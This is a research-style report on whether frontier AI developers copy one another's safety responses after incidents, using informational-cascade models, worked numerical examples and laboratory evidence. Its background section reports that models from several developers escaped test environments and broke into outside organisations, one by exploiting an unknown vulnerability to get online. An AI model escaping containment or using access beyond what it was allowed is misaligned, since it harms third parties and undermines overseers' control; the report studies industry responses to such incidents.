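# Do AI developers copy one another's safety responses after bad news? Informational cascades, threat, and how to detect copying

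## Background: copying, herding and safety responses

When one company reports an accident, its rivals often change their own practices soon afterwards. Similar changes at several companies have at least two possible explanations. The companies may be imitating one another, or each may have read the same news and reached the same conclusion independently. Economists have studied this distinction since the early 1990s, under the names *herding* and *informational cascades*. In the summer of 2026, the same question arose about the companies that build advanced AI.

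On July 21, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three organisations by its Claude models. On August 5, Meta reported a break-in by one of its models, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. On September 12, leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. They all did so within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

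Some evidence suggests that the companies copied one another. The Associated Press summary at the head of ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) says other AI companies "jumped on the bandwagon" after OpenAI, and Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own review. Other facts fit separate reactions just as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed on regulation by July 16, before any of the three disclosures. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that a few days before the September endorsements, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry and accused the two of "gambling with our lives". Every leader could judge that warning without waiting to see how the others reacted.

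### Two restaurants

An everyday example makes the terms easier to tell apart. Two restaurants, the Anchor and the Lantern, stand side by side on a street that none of the evening's diners know well. By eight o'clock the Anchor is full and the Lantern is empty.

A passer-by sees *convergence*, meaning that the diners have ended up in the same place, whatever the cause. Quite different events could have filled the restaurant. For AI developers, convergence means coming to have similar safety measures.

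Perhaps a health inspector pinned a notice to the Lantern's door at six, and each diner read it and walked next door without looking at who was eating there. The notice is a *common shock*, an event that pushes everyone the same way at once without any of them copying. It is also a *public signal*, meaning evidence that everyone sees. A *private signal* is evidence that only one person has, such as a cousin's tip that the Lantern makes good fish soup. For AI developers, a published incident report is a public signal, and the results of a developer's internal tests are a private one.

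Or perhaps there was no notice, and the first two diners went into the Anchor because each had a tip in its favour. The third had a tip for the Lantern, but she saw two people in the Anchor and nobody in the Lantern, guessed that those two had tips of their own, and decided that two tips outweighed one. So she ate at the Anchor. That is *copying*: doing something because someone else did it, when one would not have done so otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to check. A fourth diner whose tip favoured the Anchor would have gone there even if he had seen no other diners, so he is not copying, but someone watching from the pavement could not tell him apart from the third.

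*Herding* is a looser word. It covers many people making the same choice partly because they observe one another, so the fourth diner, reassured by the crowd, can belong to the herd without being a copier. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, notes that "herding" has several meanings in economics. It defines a herd as any outcome in which everyone behaves alike forever, even if they see all of one another's evidence and rightly settle on the better choice.

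In an *informational cascade*, each person's choice no longer depends on their own evidence, because other people's choices outweigh it. The third diner is in a cascade because she would have eaten at the Anchor whichever restaurant her tip had favoured. Anyone behind her can work this out, and so learns nothing from watching her go in. The next diner therefore faces the same decision, with the same two informative choices to go on, and the restaurant fills up on the basis of two tips. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish the cascade, in which a person sets private evidence aside, from the long run of identical choices that may follow. Depending on the version of the theory, either can occur without the other.

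People can also copy without being in a cascade. Suppose the third diner would have trusted a chef's tip over the crowd, but not a stranger's. If her tip came from a stranger, she copies the crowd, though her choice still depends on what she knows. A cascade includes both copiers and people who would have made the same choice anyway. The two groups behave identically there, which is a large part of why outsiders find copying so hard to detect.

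People also follow crowds to protect their reputations. A man taking clients to dinner may choose a popular restaurant over an empty one because the clients would blame him for a bad meal only at the empty one. Economists call this *reputational herding*, and it can happen even if he learns nothing about the food from the crowd. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews reputation, payoffs and learning from others as distinct effects, and sorts the evidence on investors, firms and analysts by effect.

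### Developers and their safety responses

From here on, a *developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the frontier of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI come up most often. A wider group of companies has published policies for handling severe risks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. That is a much shorter queue than the one in the economists' model, and the companies have ties to one another, since some of them hire one another's staff and use the same outside testers.

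A *safety response* is a dated, observable change that a developer makes to reduce harm, such as a new safeguard, test, access limit, pause or policy. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, 2026. OpenAI put stricter controls on its research infrastructure, which slowed its research somewhat. An *incident disclosure* is a public statement, by a developer or by someone else, that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its break-in the week before OpenAI said its own models had caused it.

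When a company's leader speaks in favour of slower development, the company has not made a safety response until it actually slows down. If rivals endorse the same idea within hours, they may be copying only a position. The Associated Press made a similar distinction that week in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), whose headline ends "Putting it into practice is harder."

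A published policy counts as a safety response because it has a date and anyone can read it, but a company can adopt the text without following it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures that show where content came from, such as watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Comparing only the companies' promises would therefore have overstated how similarly they behaved.

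### Why it matters whether developers copy

Copying can spread a good safety measure quickly. Developers that copy it do not have to work it out themselves, and they may avoid learning they need it through an accident of their own.

Written safety policies became normal practice in a little over two years. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, after developing it with METR, and METR published a broader proposal the same month, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies, more than half of them that year. It is less clear how much of this was copying. The Seoul promise gave each company its own reason to write a policy, and all of them could read METR's proposal,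 so similar documents could have appeared even if no company had looked at another's.

Copied measures can mislead observers, who tend to count them as independent judgments. Suppose that five developers each test their models for the same hazard, that each test gives the right answer seven times in ten, and that all five then adopt a safeguard. An observer who started at even odds, and who knows that each developer relied on its own test, should now put the odds that the hazard is real at about 69 to 1. If only the first two relied on their tests, and the other three would have followed them whatever their own tests showed, the odds are about 5 to 1. A regulator cannot tell which situation holds from the number of adopters alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that in the simplest version of the model, even when everyone's evidence is very weak, fewer than four people on average act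 on their own evidence before a cascade begins.

Followers may also stop gathering their own evidence. The same survey notes that when evidence is costly to gather, being able to watch others tends to reduce the incentive to do so. A developer that intends to adopt whatever its rivals adopt has less reason to pay for a thorough test of its own, and the industry then knows less about the hazard than its apparent agreement suggests.

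Copying can also make developers less safe, because a cascade can settle on the worse option. If the first two developers to look at a hazard decide that a safeguard is not worth adopting, later ones may take their inaction as evidence that the hazard is minor. A cascade of inaction is as fragile as a cascade of adoption. People in either are close to indifferent between their options, so a small piece of public news can reverse the behaviour of all of them, and developers could drop a safeguard they had adopted by copying.

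Copying could also leave every developer with the same weakness. Anthropic and Meta both used Irregular, an outside testing company, for cybersecurity tests, and at both companies a misconfigured test gave a model unintended internet access. OpenAI's case was different, as Reuters explained in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), because its agent found and exploited an unknown vulnerability to get online. Nothing suggests that Meta chose Irregular because Anthropic had, or the reverse. But if developers do copy one another's testing arrangements, they will also copy weaknesses like the one Anthropic and Meta shared through Irregular.

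Written policies could share gaps on a larger scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of them concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, while a minority also cover risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale. If later companies took their list of hazards from earlier ones, whatever the first list omitted is probably missing from the others. However, the differences between the policies are some evidence against wholesale copying. The policies define their risk thresholds differently, prescribe tests at different intervals, and differ on whether the most serious measures should include deleting a model's weights or only pausing development. Companies that copied the outline of a policy seem to have filled in the details themselves.

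### Three questions

Whether developers copy one another's safety responses after bad news is really three questions.

One theoretical question is whether the economists' model of informational cascades predicts more copying under threat. According to some research, people imitate more when they are frightened or unsure. But a frightening incident also gives each developer its own reason to act, and a developer that would have acted whatever the others did is not copying.

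Another question is whether the model's assumptions hold for AI developers. Its diners choose once, in a fixed order, and see what earlier diners chose but not why. Developers make many choices over many months and sometimes publish their reasons. Anthropic described how many test runs it had reviewed, what its models did in each incident and what it planned to change, and it urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. A rival who reads that account has much more information than a diner who sees only which restaurant others chose.

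The last question is whether anyone could detect copying. Developers that copy and developers that react separately to the same news may both act within days, so counting adopters and listing dates is not enough to tell them apart. That also takes some evidence of what a developer would have done if its rivals had done nothing.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested directly whether one AI developer's safety response caused another's. Searches of preprints, news and the wider web found comparisons of developers' safety policies, proposals for reporting AI incidents and a large literature on herding in financial markets. The evidence therefore has to come from other industries, experiments on imitation, and the dated record of what AI developers did and the reasons they gave.

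## How an informational cascade forms

Two 1992 papers independently showed how people with no wish to conform can still end up ignoring what they know: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Banerjee's opening example resembles the Anchor and the Lantern, except that a hundred diners all know beforehand that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being better than restaurant B. Ninety-nine have a private tip for B, but the one with a tip for A happens to choose first. The second diner infers the first diner's tip from that choice, and it cancels out her own tip for B. That leaves her with the 51 per cent, so she goes to A and the cascade begins. All hundred eat at A, although anyone who could see all the tips would be practically certain that B was better.

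### Three developers and one safeguard

Suppose that three imaginary developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, decide in that order whether to adopt a safeguard against a possible hazard. As in the simplest model in the paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, they all start out thinking that the hazard is as likely to be real as not. Each has an *adoption threshold*, the probability that the hazard is real above which the safeguard is worth adopting. Here the threshold is one half for all three.

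Each developer runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability p, whether or not the hazard is real. In this example, p is 0.7. Each developer can see the earlier developers' choices but not their test results. A developer that finds the two options equally good flips a coin.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A positive result has a probability of 0.7 if the hazard is real and 0.3 if it is not, so it multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by 7/3, or about 2.33. A negative result multiplies them by 3/7.

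Alder has only its own test to go on. A positive result gives odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 70 per cent, so Alder adopts. A negative result gives a probability of 30 per cent, so Alder declines. Everyone can therefore work out Alder's result from its choice.

Suppose Alder adopts. If Birch's test is also positive, the odds rise to 49 to 9, or 84 per cent, and Birch adopts. If Birch's test is negative, it cancels Alder's positive one, so Birch is back at even odds and flips a coin.

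Cedar sees two adoptions. It knows that Alder's test was positive, but Birch may have adopted on a coin flip. If the hazard is real, the chance that Birch would adopt after Alder is 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. If it is not, the chance is 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. Birch's adoption multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, much less than if Cedar could see a positive test result from Birch. The two adoptions put the odds at 3.05 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

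Suppose Cedar's own test is negative. The odds fall to 1.31 to 1, a probability of 57 per cent, which is still slightly above the threshold, so Cedar adopts. It would also have adopted after a positive result, so its choice no longer depends on its own evidence and it is in a cascade. *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* (Romano, 2009) works through the same steps for signals that are right two times in three. There, the third decision-maker, holding a contrary signal, reaches a probability of five in nine, or 56 per cent, a similarly thin margin.

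A fourth developer, Dogwood, and all those after it face the same decision as Cedar, much as the later diners did at the Anchor. The hundredth developer sees ninety-nine adoptions but should still put the probability of the hazard at 75 per cent.

Two refusals at the start produce a cascade of refusals in the same way. If Alder adopts and Birch declines, Birch's test must have been negative, because a positive one would have led it to adopt. The two results cancel out, and Cedar decides based on its own test, as Alder did.

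### How often the crowd is right

The long-run odds of a correct cascade follow from what the first pair does. Suppose the hazard is real. Alder and Birch both adopt with probability p(1+p)/2, which is 0.595 when p is 0.7. They both decline with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, or 0.195. With the remaining probability, p(1−p) or 0.21, they split, and the next pair starts afresh under the same conditions. Every pair that fails to split starts a cascade, so the chance that the eventual cascade is correct is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195). In general it is

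p(p+1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

For p = 0.7, this gives about a 75 per cent chance that everyone settles on the right choice, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that everyone settles on the wrong one. A developer that looked only at its own test would be right 70 per cent of the time, so watching the others adds about five percentage points. If eleven developers instead pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

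Cascades also start early. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when private signals are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people have chosen is below 0.1 per cent.

These figures assume that undecided people flip a coin. If they instead follow their own signal, as in the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the chance of a correct cascade becomes p²/[p² + (1−p)²].

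| Accuracy of each private test | Chance of a correct cascade if undecided developers flip a coin | Chance of a correct cascade if they follow their own test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 69% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

If tests are 70 per cent accurate, the change raises the chance that everyone further back chooses correctly by nine percentage points. Birch gains nothing from it, since it is undecided, but its choice now always reveals its test result. Banerjee calls the general problem a "herd externality". People who follow the crowd harm those behind them by hiding what they know, and have no reason to take that harm into account.

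### Why a little news can break a cascade

Because the developers' shared belief stays at 75 per cent however many of them adopt, new evidence has to be weighed against only the first two choices. Suppose a thousand developers have adopted the safeguard when an outside laboratory publishes a negative result from a test as accurate as their own. The odds fall from 3.05:1 to 1.31:1. The next developer will then adopt if its own test is positive and decline if it is negative, which ends the cascade. In this example, a negative result from a test that is right only 57 per cent of the time would also be enough to end it.

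Adoption can continue after a cascade breaks. If the hazard is real, most of the developers that go back to relying on their own tests will get positive results and adopt the safety response anyway.

Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with other kinds of conformity. When people conform because the group punishes dissenters, or because a product works better the more people use it, each new member makes the pattern harder to break, whereas later followers do not strengthen a cascade. Their paper gives the example of growers in a New Mexico village who took up a hybrid seed corn that yielded three times as much as the old kind. By 1947, two years after it arrived, 60 per cent of them were using it, but two years later only 3 per cent were, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The example is only suggestive, since by then the growers had eaten the corn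 and no longer had to rely on their neighbours' choices.

The timing of public news matters too. Once a cascade has begun, more public evidence can only help, because people's choices no longer reveal any information that the news might obscure. Before anyone has chosen, weak news can leave some people worse off. If a weak report moves the starting odds slightly above even, Birch is no longer undecided after Alder adopts. Like the second person in Banerjee's queue, it adopts whatever its own test result, so a single positive result starts a cascade. Without the report, a cascade of adoption would have needed two adoptions, which together provide about as much evidence as 1.3 positive results.

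Repeated public news is much more effective at correcting mistaken cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often the thousandth person in a queue would be in the correct cascade if each private signal were right 75 per cent of the time. The figure is 81 per cent with no public signals, 86 per cent with an average of one per thousand people, and 98 per cent with an average of ten, even though each public signal is no more accurate than a private one. A steady supply of published test results or incident reports would therefore correct most mistaken cascades, even if each item were weak evidence.

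### Which assumptions produce the result

In the model, people choose once, in a fixed order, between two options. They see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Their private signals are independent of one another, equally accurate, and never conclusive. Each option has the same payoff for everyone, and that payoff doesn't depend on what others choose. Some of these assumptions create the cascade, while others only simplify the math or exclude other explanations.

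Cascades depend above all on developers seeing one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. If they could also see one another's test results, each new result would add to the shared evidence whatever the developer that ran the test chose to do. A long enough run of contrary results would then change everyone's choice, and with enough developers, the shared evidence would settle the question. If developers could see neither results nor choices, each would act on its own test and have nothing to copy.

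The small number of options matters nearly as much, because a yes or a no doesn't show how confident a developer is. Suppose instead that each developer could set a safeguard's strictness anywhere from 0 to 1, and did best by setting it equal to its estimate of the probability that the hazard is real. Cedar would choose a higher setting after a positive test than after a negative one, so Dogwood could work out Cedar's result from the setting. No cascade would form, and later developers would learn the truth almost perfectly.

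A continuous scale of options does not always prevent a cascade. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a scale that stops at 3/4. Everyone whose estimate is above 3/4 picks the maximum, and a cascade can begin there. Adding a few options can even make matters worse if people settle too early on an attractive compromise. In Banerjee's formal model, people can choose any point on a line but still herd. Only the exactly correct point brings any reward, so they gain nothing by choosing a point between their own signal and the crowd's choice.

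Very strong private evidence also defeats a cascade. In the example above, any developer with a negative test that is more than about 75 per cent accurate would decline, however many others had adopted. Smith and Sørensen proved the general result in 2000, and the same survey explains it. If there is always some chance, however small, that the next person's evidence will be strong enough to overturn the crowd's view, a mistaken herd eventually ends and people settle on the right choice. But if the strength of private evidence is limited, they may settle on the wrong choice permanently. In practice, observers may be unable to tell these two cases apart, because a correction that depends on a very rare signal may take a very long time.

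Assuming that all the tests are equally accurate mainly keeps the arithmetic simple. If accuracy differs, the order in which developers decide can matter a lot. If Alder's test were even slightly better than the others', Birch and everyone after it would follow Alder whatever their own tests showed, and the whole industry would be relying on a single test. If the most accurate developer decided late, it could break a cascade based on weaker evidence. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones.

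A cascade does not require people to decide in a strict order, as long as enough of them decide after seeing what others did. The timing changes when people can choose when to act, a choice the next section discusses.

A cascade wastes more information when the signals are independent, because many independent tests would together give an almost certain answer. If the tests share a source of error, less information is lost, and earlier choices also deserve less weight. If two developers adopt a safeguard after hiring the same outside tester, their choices are closer to one piece of evidence than two. A third developer that treats those choices as independent will follow them too readily.

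Because the model assumes equal costs and benefits, Cedar can treat Alder's adoption as evidence about the hazard. If Cedar knew that the safeguard cost Alder almost nothing, Cedar would learn little from the adoption. The model also assumes that nobody's payoff depends on other people's choices. A cascade can form without this assumption, but it excludes other reasons for acting alike, such as reputational herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that, outside the model, the case for a cascade or some similar cause is stronger when people behave alike even though they would do better by being different.

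### Laboratory tests

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely see what each person privately knew. In an experiment, they hand out the private signals themselves, so they can tell when someone has ignored one.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt's 1997 experiment became the model for later ones. These experiments begin with a random choice between two urns that hold different mixtures of coloured balls. Each participant privately sees the colour of one ball from the chosen urn. The participants then take turns guessing which urn it is, and each hears all the earlier guesses. In Anderson and Holt's version, the ball's colour indicated the correct urn two times in three, and six people guessed in each round.

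The results partly supported the theory. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues compared Anderson and Holt's rounds with their own. A cascade formed and lasted to the sixth guess in 64 per cent of Anderson and Holt's rounds. But participants whose ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for those whose ball agreed with it. Most of those who broke away were evidently acting on their own evidence.

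Six guesses are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues used queues of 20 and 40 people. Their participants, students at Caltech and UCLA, earned a dollar for a right guess and ten cents for a wrong one. Each urn held nine balls, and either five or six of them were the urn's main colour, depending on the session. With five, a single ball was very weak evidence. According to the theory, nearly every round should have produced one cascade that lasted to the end. This happened in only 17 of the 206 rounds with 20 people and 8 of the 116 rounds with 40. Typically a cascade formed, collapsed after a few guesses and formed again, three or more times in a round.

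The breaks also helped people find the truth. After a correct cascade broke, a wrong one replaced it less than 6 per cent of the time, whereas a correct cascade replaced a broken wrong one more than 21 per cent of the time. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when they have more to lose. Someone whose own ball matches the crowd's choice has more to lose by breaking away than someone whose ball doesn't, so whoever breaks away has probably seen a ball that doesn't match. For the same reason, each further person who stays with the crowd adds a little evidence in its favour. A long run of identical choices therefore deserves more trust than the first two alone, unlike in the original model.

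Unbroken cascades were much more common when the private evidence was stronger. They appeared in 5 of 172 rounds with the weaker urns and in 20 of 150 with the stronger ones. In a single extra session, in which a ball was right three times in four, they appeared in 28 of 30. Lasting cascades can therefore happen, although they were rare when each person knew little. The extra session suggests that they may be common when each person knows more.

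Anderson and Holt's design cannot easily distinguish a cascade from a herd whose members each happen to agree with the crowd. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, kept the choice between two actions but replaced the coloured ball with a signal that could take any value in a range. Before seeing the signal, each participant chose a cutoff, and would take one action if the signal was above it and the other if it was below. A participant who sets the cutoff at either end of the range is in a cascade, because they will take the same action whatever the signal is. If the cutoff is inside the range, the participant may still join the crowd, but a signal on the other side of the cutoff would have led them to leave it. Romano reports that Çelen and Kariv found some herds that were not cascades, which a record of choices alone would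 not have revealed.

In a later experiment by Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, participants saw the action of the person before them and also received that person's advice. In theory the two were equally informative, but participants followed the advice more readily than they copied the action. A developer may therefore follow a rival's published recommendation more readily than it copies a change it sees the rival make.

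The broadest evidence comes from *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), which pooled 13 experiments of this kind. They covered 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. With so many decisions, Weizsäcker could calculate from the results which choice would have paid best in each situation. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own signal, they did so less than half the time. In those situations they earned 53 per cent of what they could have, barely more than they would have by guessing.

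A person who weighed the evidence correctly would abandon their own signal as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. In a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) questioned how Weizsäcker had measured success. Using a better measure, they confirmed that people depart from the rational standard, but by significantly less than Weizsäcker had estimated. Goeree and colleagues also found strong evidence that people overweight their own information. People in these experiments therefore herd less than the model predicts, though estimates of the difference vary.

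Suppose that everyone in a queue is this stubborn, dropping their own signal only when the odds against it are worse than 2 to 1, and knows that the others do the same. If each signal is right five times in nine, it takes five identical choices in a row, rather than two, before the next person sets aside a contrary signal. If signals are right two times in three, it takes three, and if they are right three times in four, two are still enough. AI developers' decisions differ from students' guesses about the colour of an urn, and developers seldom know how accurate their own tests are. But if they trust those tests as much as the participants trusted a single coloured ball, one or two rivals' safety measures will seldom be enough to make them disregard a weak result of their own.

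## What a threat changes in the model

Alder, Birch and Cedar started at even odds and adopted the safeguard if they thought the hazard more likely than not. An incident disclosure can raise the starting odds by making developers think the hazard is more likely to be real. It can also lower the threshold for adopting the safeguard by raising their estimate of the damage the hazard would do. Finally, it can show developers that their own tests are less reliable than they had assumed. These three changes affect copying differently, although people might call any of them a greater threat.

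### The adoption threshold

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer c whether or not the hazard is real, and saves it a loss of L if the hazard is real. A developer that puts the probability of the hazard at q expects the safeguard to save it q × L. It should therefore adopt when q × L is greater than c, or equivalently when

q > c/L.

The adoption threshold is c/L. *Cascades in Automation and Technology Adoption* (Klix, 2026), a master's thesis on how firms take up new technology, derives a general version. Its threshold is a firm's loss from adopting wrongly, divided by the difference in payoff between adopting rightly and adopting wrongly. When a safeguard's payoffs are measured relative to going without it, these two amounts are c and L.

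L is the developer's own loss, which may be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. A disclosure that leads to lawsuits or new regulation can therefore raise L and lower the threshold, even if nobody learns anything about the hazard.

### One safeguard and four sizes of loss

In this invented example, a safeguard costs $15 million. Every developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the hazard is real, and every private test is right 70 per cent of the time. A positive result raises Alder's estimate to 37 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to 9.7 per cent.

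If the hazard would cost each developer $30 million, the threshold is 50 per cent. Alder declines even after a positive test, so Birch learns nothing from Alder's choice and faces the same decision, and nobody ever adopts. Two positive results together would have raised the estimate to 58 per cent, which is above the threshold, but no developer ever sees two.

If the loss is $100 million, the threshold falls to 15 per cent and Alder follows its test. If Alder adopts and Birch's test is negative, Alder's positive result and Birch's negative one cancel out, which puts Birch back at 20 per cent. That is still above the threshold, so Birch adopts anyway, and a cascade has started after a single adoption.

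Suppose instead that Alder declines. Birch then adopts if its own test is positive, because the results again cancel out, and declines if it is negative. If Birch adopts, Cedar is in the same position as Alder was at the start. If Birch also declines, even a positive test would leave Cedar at only 9.7 per cent, so Cedar and everyone after it decline.

These steps give the chance, A, that a cascade of adoption eventually forms. If the hazard is not real, Alder gets a false positive with probability 0.3 and starts the cascade immediately. Alder declines and Birch adopts with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the process then starts again. So A = 0.3 + 0.21A, which gives A = 0.3/0.79, or 38 per cent. If the hazard is real, the same reasoning gives 0.7/0.79, or 89 per cent. Klix derives the same formulas for any threshold slightly below the starting belief.

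If the loss is $300 million, the threshold is 5 per cent. Alder adopts even after a negative test, and so does every other developer. None of them is copying, because each would have adopted without seeing what the others did.

The table adds a loss of $50 million. At that loss, one refusal starts a cascade of refusals, but it takes two adoptions to start a cascade of adoption.

| Loss if the hazard is real | Adoption threshold | Later developers that adopt if it is real | Later developers that adopt if it is not | Later developers that adopt only because others did |
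|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $50 million | 30% | 62% | 11% | 10% |
| $100 million | 15% | 89% | 38% | 27% |
| $300 million | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last column counts developers that adopt despite a negative test but would have declined if they hadn't seen anyone else's choice. This copying begins when the loss passes about $41 million, becomes more common at $75 million and disappears at $155 million. Some developers also copy inaction, declining despite a positive test. They make up 27 per cent of later developers at a loss of $50 million and 16 per cent at $100 million, but there are none at $30 million or $300 million.

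In this model, copying is most common at moderate levels of threat, and an extreme threat makes developers behave alike without copying. The abrupt changes come from tests with only two possible results, but the eventual decline in copying has a more general cause. A developer can copy a safeguard only if it would not have adopted that safeguard alone, and there are fewer such developers as the threat grows.

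The $300 million case also shows why checking whether developers ignored their own evidence isn't enough to detect copying. Even Alder ignores its test, so it is formally in a cascade, although it has nobody to follow.

At the middle threat level, where the loss is $100 million, copying lowers a developer's expected cost even though it spreads useless safeguards. A developer relying only on its own test adopts a useless safeguard 30 per cent of the time and misses a useful one 30 per cent of the time. For a developer late in the queue, the figures are 38 and 11 per cent. The expected cost, including both the safeguard and the losses from missed hazards, is $11.7 million for the developer relying on its own test and $9.5 million for the late one. It would be $3 million if every developer knew whether the safeguard was useful.

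A cascade that starts after one adoption is also fragile. When Birch overrules its negative test, it spends $15 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. Participants in the experiments Weizsäcker pooled usually wanted a stronger reason than that to abandon their own signals. If developers are similar, they may need to see two adoptions rather than one before overruling their own tests.

### Stronger beliefs and weaker tests

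Raising the belief that the hazard is real has much the same effect as raising the loss, because each developer's decision depends on how its belief compares with the threshold. In the example, increasing the starting belief from 20 to 59 per cent would change every developer's decisions exactly as increasing the loss from $30 million to $100 million would. An outsider who saw only which developers adopted could not tell whether the belief or the loss had changed.

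Bad news can therefore increase copying or remove it, depending on how convincing the news is. Suppose the loss stays at $30 million and an incident report is as strong as one positive test that everyone can see. The shared estimate rises to 37 per cent, and developers start to act on their own tests and on one another's decisions. If the report is as strong as two positive tests, the estimate is 58 per cent and a single adoption starts a cascade. If it is as strong as three, the estimate is 76 per cent and the report alone is enough to make every developer adopt, regardless of its own test results.

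Noisier private evidence can also either increase copying or eliminate it. With a loss of $100 million, reducing the accuracy of every test from 70 to 60 per cent raises the share of later developers that copy an adoption from 27 to 32 per cent. But below about 59 per cent accuracy, even a developer acting alone would adopt after a negative test, so copying disappears. Bikhchandani and colleagues found in 1992 that cascades tend to start later when signals are less precise, because early decision-makers disagree more often.

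Copying increases more clearly when only some developers are unsure of their evidence. Suppose the loss is $50 million and Alder's test is still right 70 per cent of the time, but Birch's is now right only 55 per cent of the time. Birch would not adopt on the basis of a positive test alone, but after seeing Alder adopt, it would do so even if its own test were negative. An incident could create this kind of gap if the developer involved had detailed logs and its rivals had only a press release.

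### Waiting, then rushing

In the model so far, each developer has had to decide as soon as its turn came. Real developers can wait, and bad news affects how long they are willing to wait.

Suppose Alder has a positive test, which puts the probability that the hazard is real at 37 per cent, and could learn the truth by waiting a month to see what others do. Adopting the safeguard now costs $15 million. If Alder waits, it will pay for the safeguard only if the hazard is real, but it will then also bear that month's losses. Waiting is cheaper on average if those losses would be less than about $26 million, which is roughly a quarter of a $100 million loss or a twelfth of a $300 million one. The size of the threat therefore matters less here than how quickly the harm would arrive. Even a developer facing a $300 million loss may wait if most of the loss is years away.

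But if everyone waits, nobody learns anything. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, analysed this problem for firms that can invest now or later. In their model, more firms have an opportunity to invest when returns are high, so each firm that invests gives the others some evidence that returns are high. Nobody invests when investing looks unprofitable, and everybody invests at once when it looks so profitable that even learning everything next period would not justify the delay.

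Between those extremes, firms in equilibrium invest at random, with a probability that leaves each one indifferent between investing and waiting. A firm would do better to wait and learn from the others if they were all about to invest, but it would gain nothing by waiting if none of them ever would. With many firms, very few invest for a while, and then investment either surges or collapses.

In equilibrium, the firms earn no more on average than if they could not see one another, because what they lose by waiting cancels what they gain by learning. Chamley and Gale found that when there are many very patient firms, they almost never invest in a bad project but sometimes all fail to invest in a good one. Pastine and Pastine (2006), in *Social Learning in Continuous Time*, extended the model and found that this collective failure becomes more likely as firms become more patient. The equivalent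 failure for safeguards is that every developer waits for someone else to act on a real hazard.

A rush can also depend on very little evidence. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by Zhang in which each firm knows how accurate its own signal is, but not the others'. The better a firm's signal, the less it gains by waiting. All the firms wait until the best-informed one acts, and then the others immediately make the same choice. So several developers could announce the same safeguard within days because one of them had run one good test.

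These models assume that a decision is final. A developer has less reason to wait before adopting a safeguard if it can drop the safeguard later with little loss, or if going first brings an advantage, such as a better reputation with regulators. Mason and Weeds (2003) found that a first-mover advantage reduces the value of waiting and can eliminate it.

### Competition between developers

In the basic model, Birch cares about Alder's choice only because of what it reveals about the hazard. But competitors also affect each other's profits. Suppose a safeguard makes a product slower or more restrictive, so that a developer that adopts it loses $30 million of business if its main rival does not. If the hazard would cause a loss of $100 million, the developer's threshold for adopting is 45 per cent when its rival has not adopted and 15 per cent once it has.

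A developer with a positive test and an estimate of 37 per cent would decline in the first situation and adopt in the second, even if it learned nothing about the hazard from its rival's choice. This is copying, because the developer would not otherwise have adopted, but it isn't a cascade. Competition of this kind makes developers less willing to adopt a safeguard first and more willing to adopt it once a rival has.

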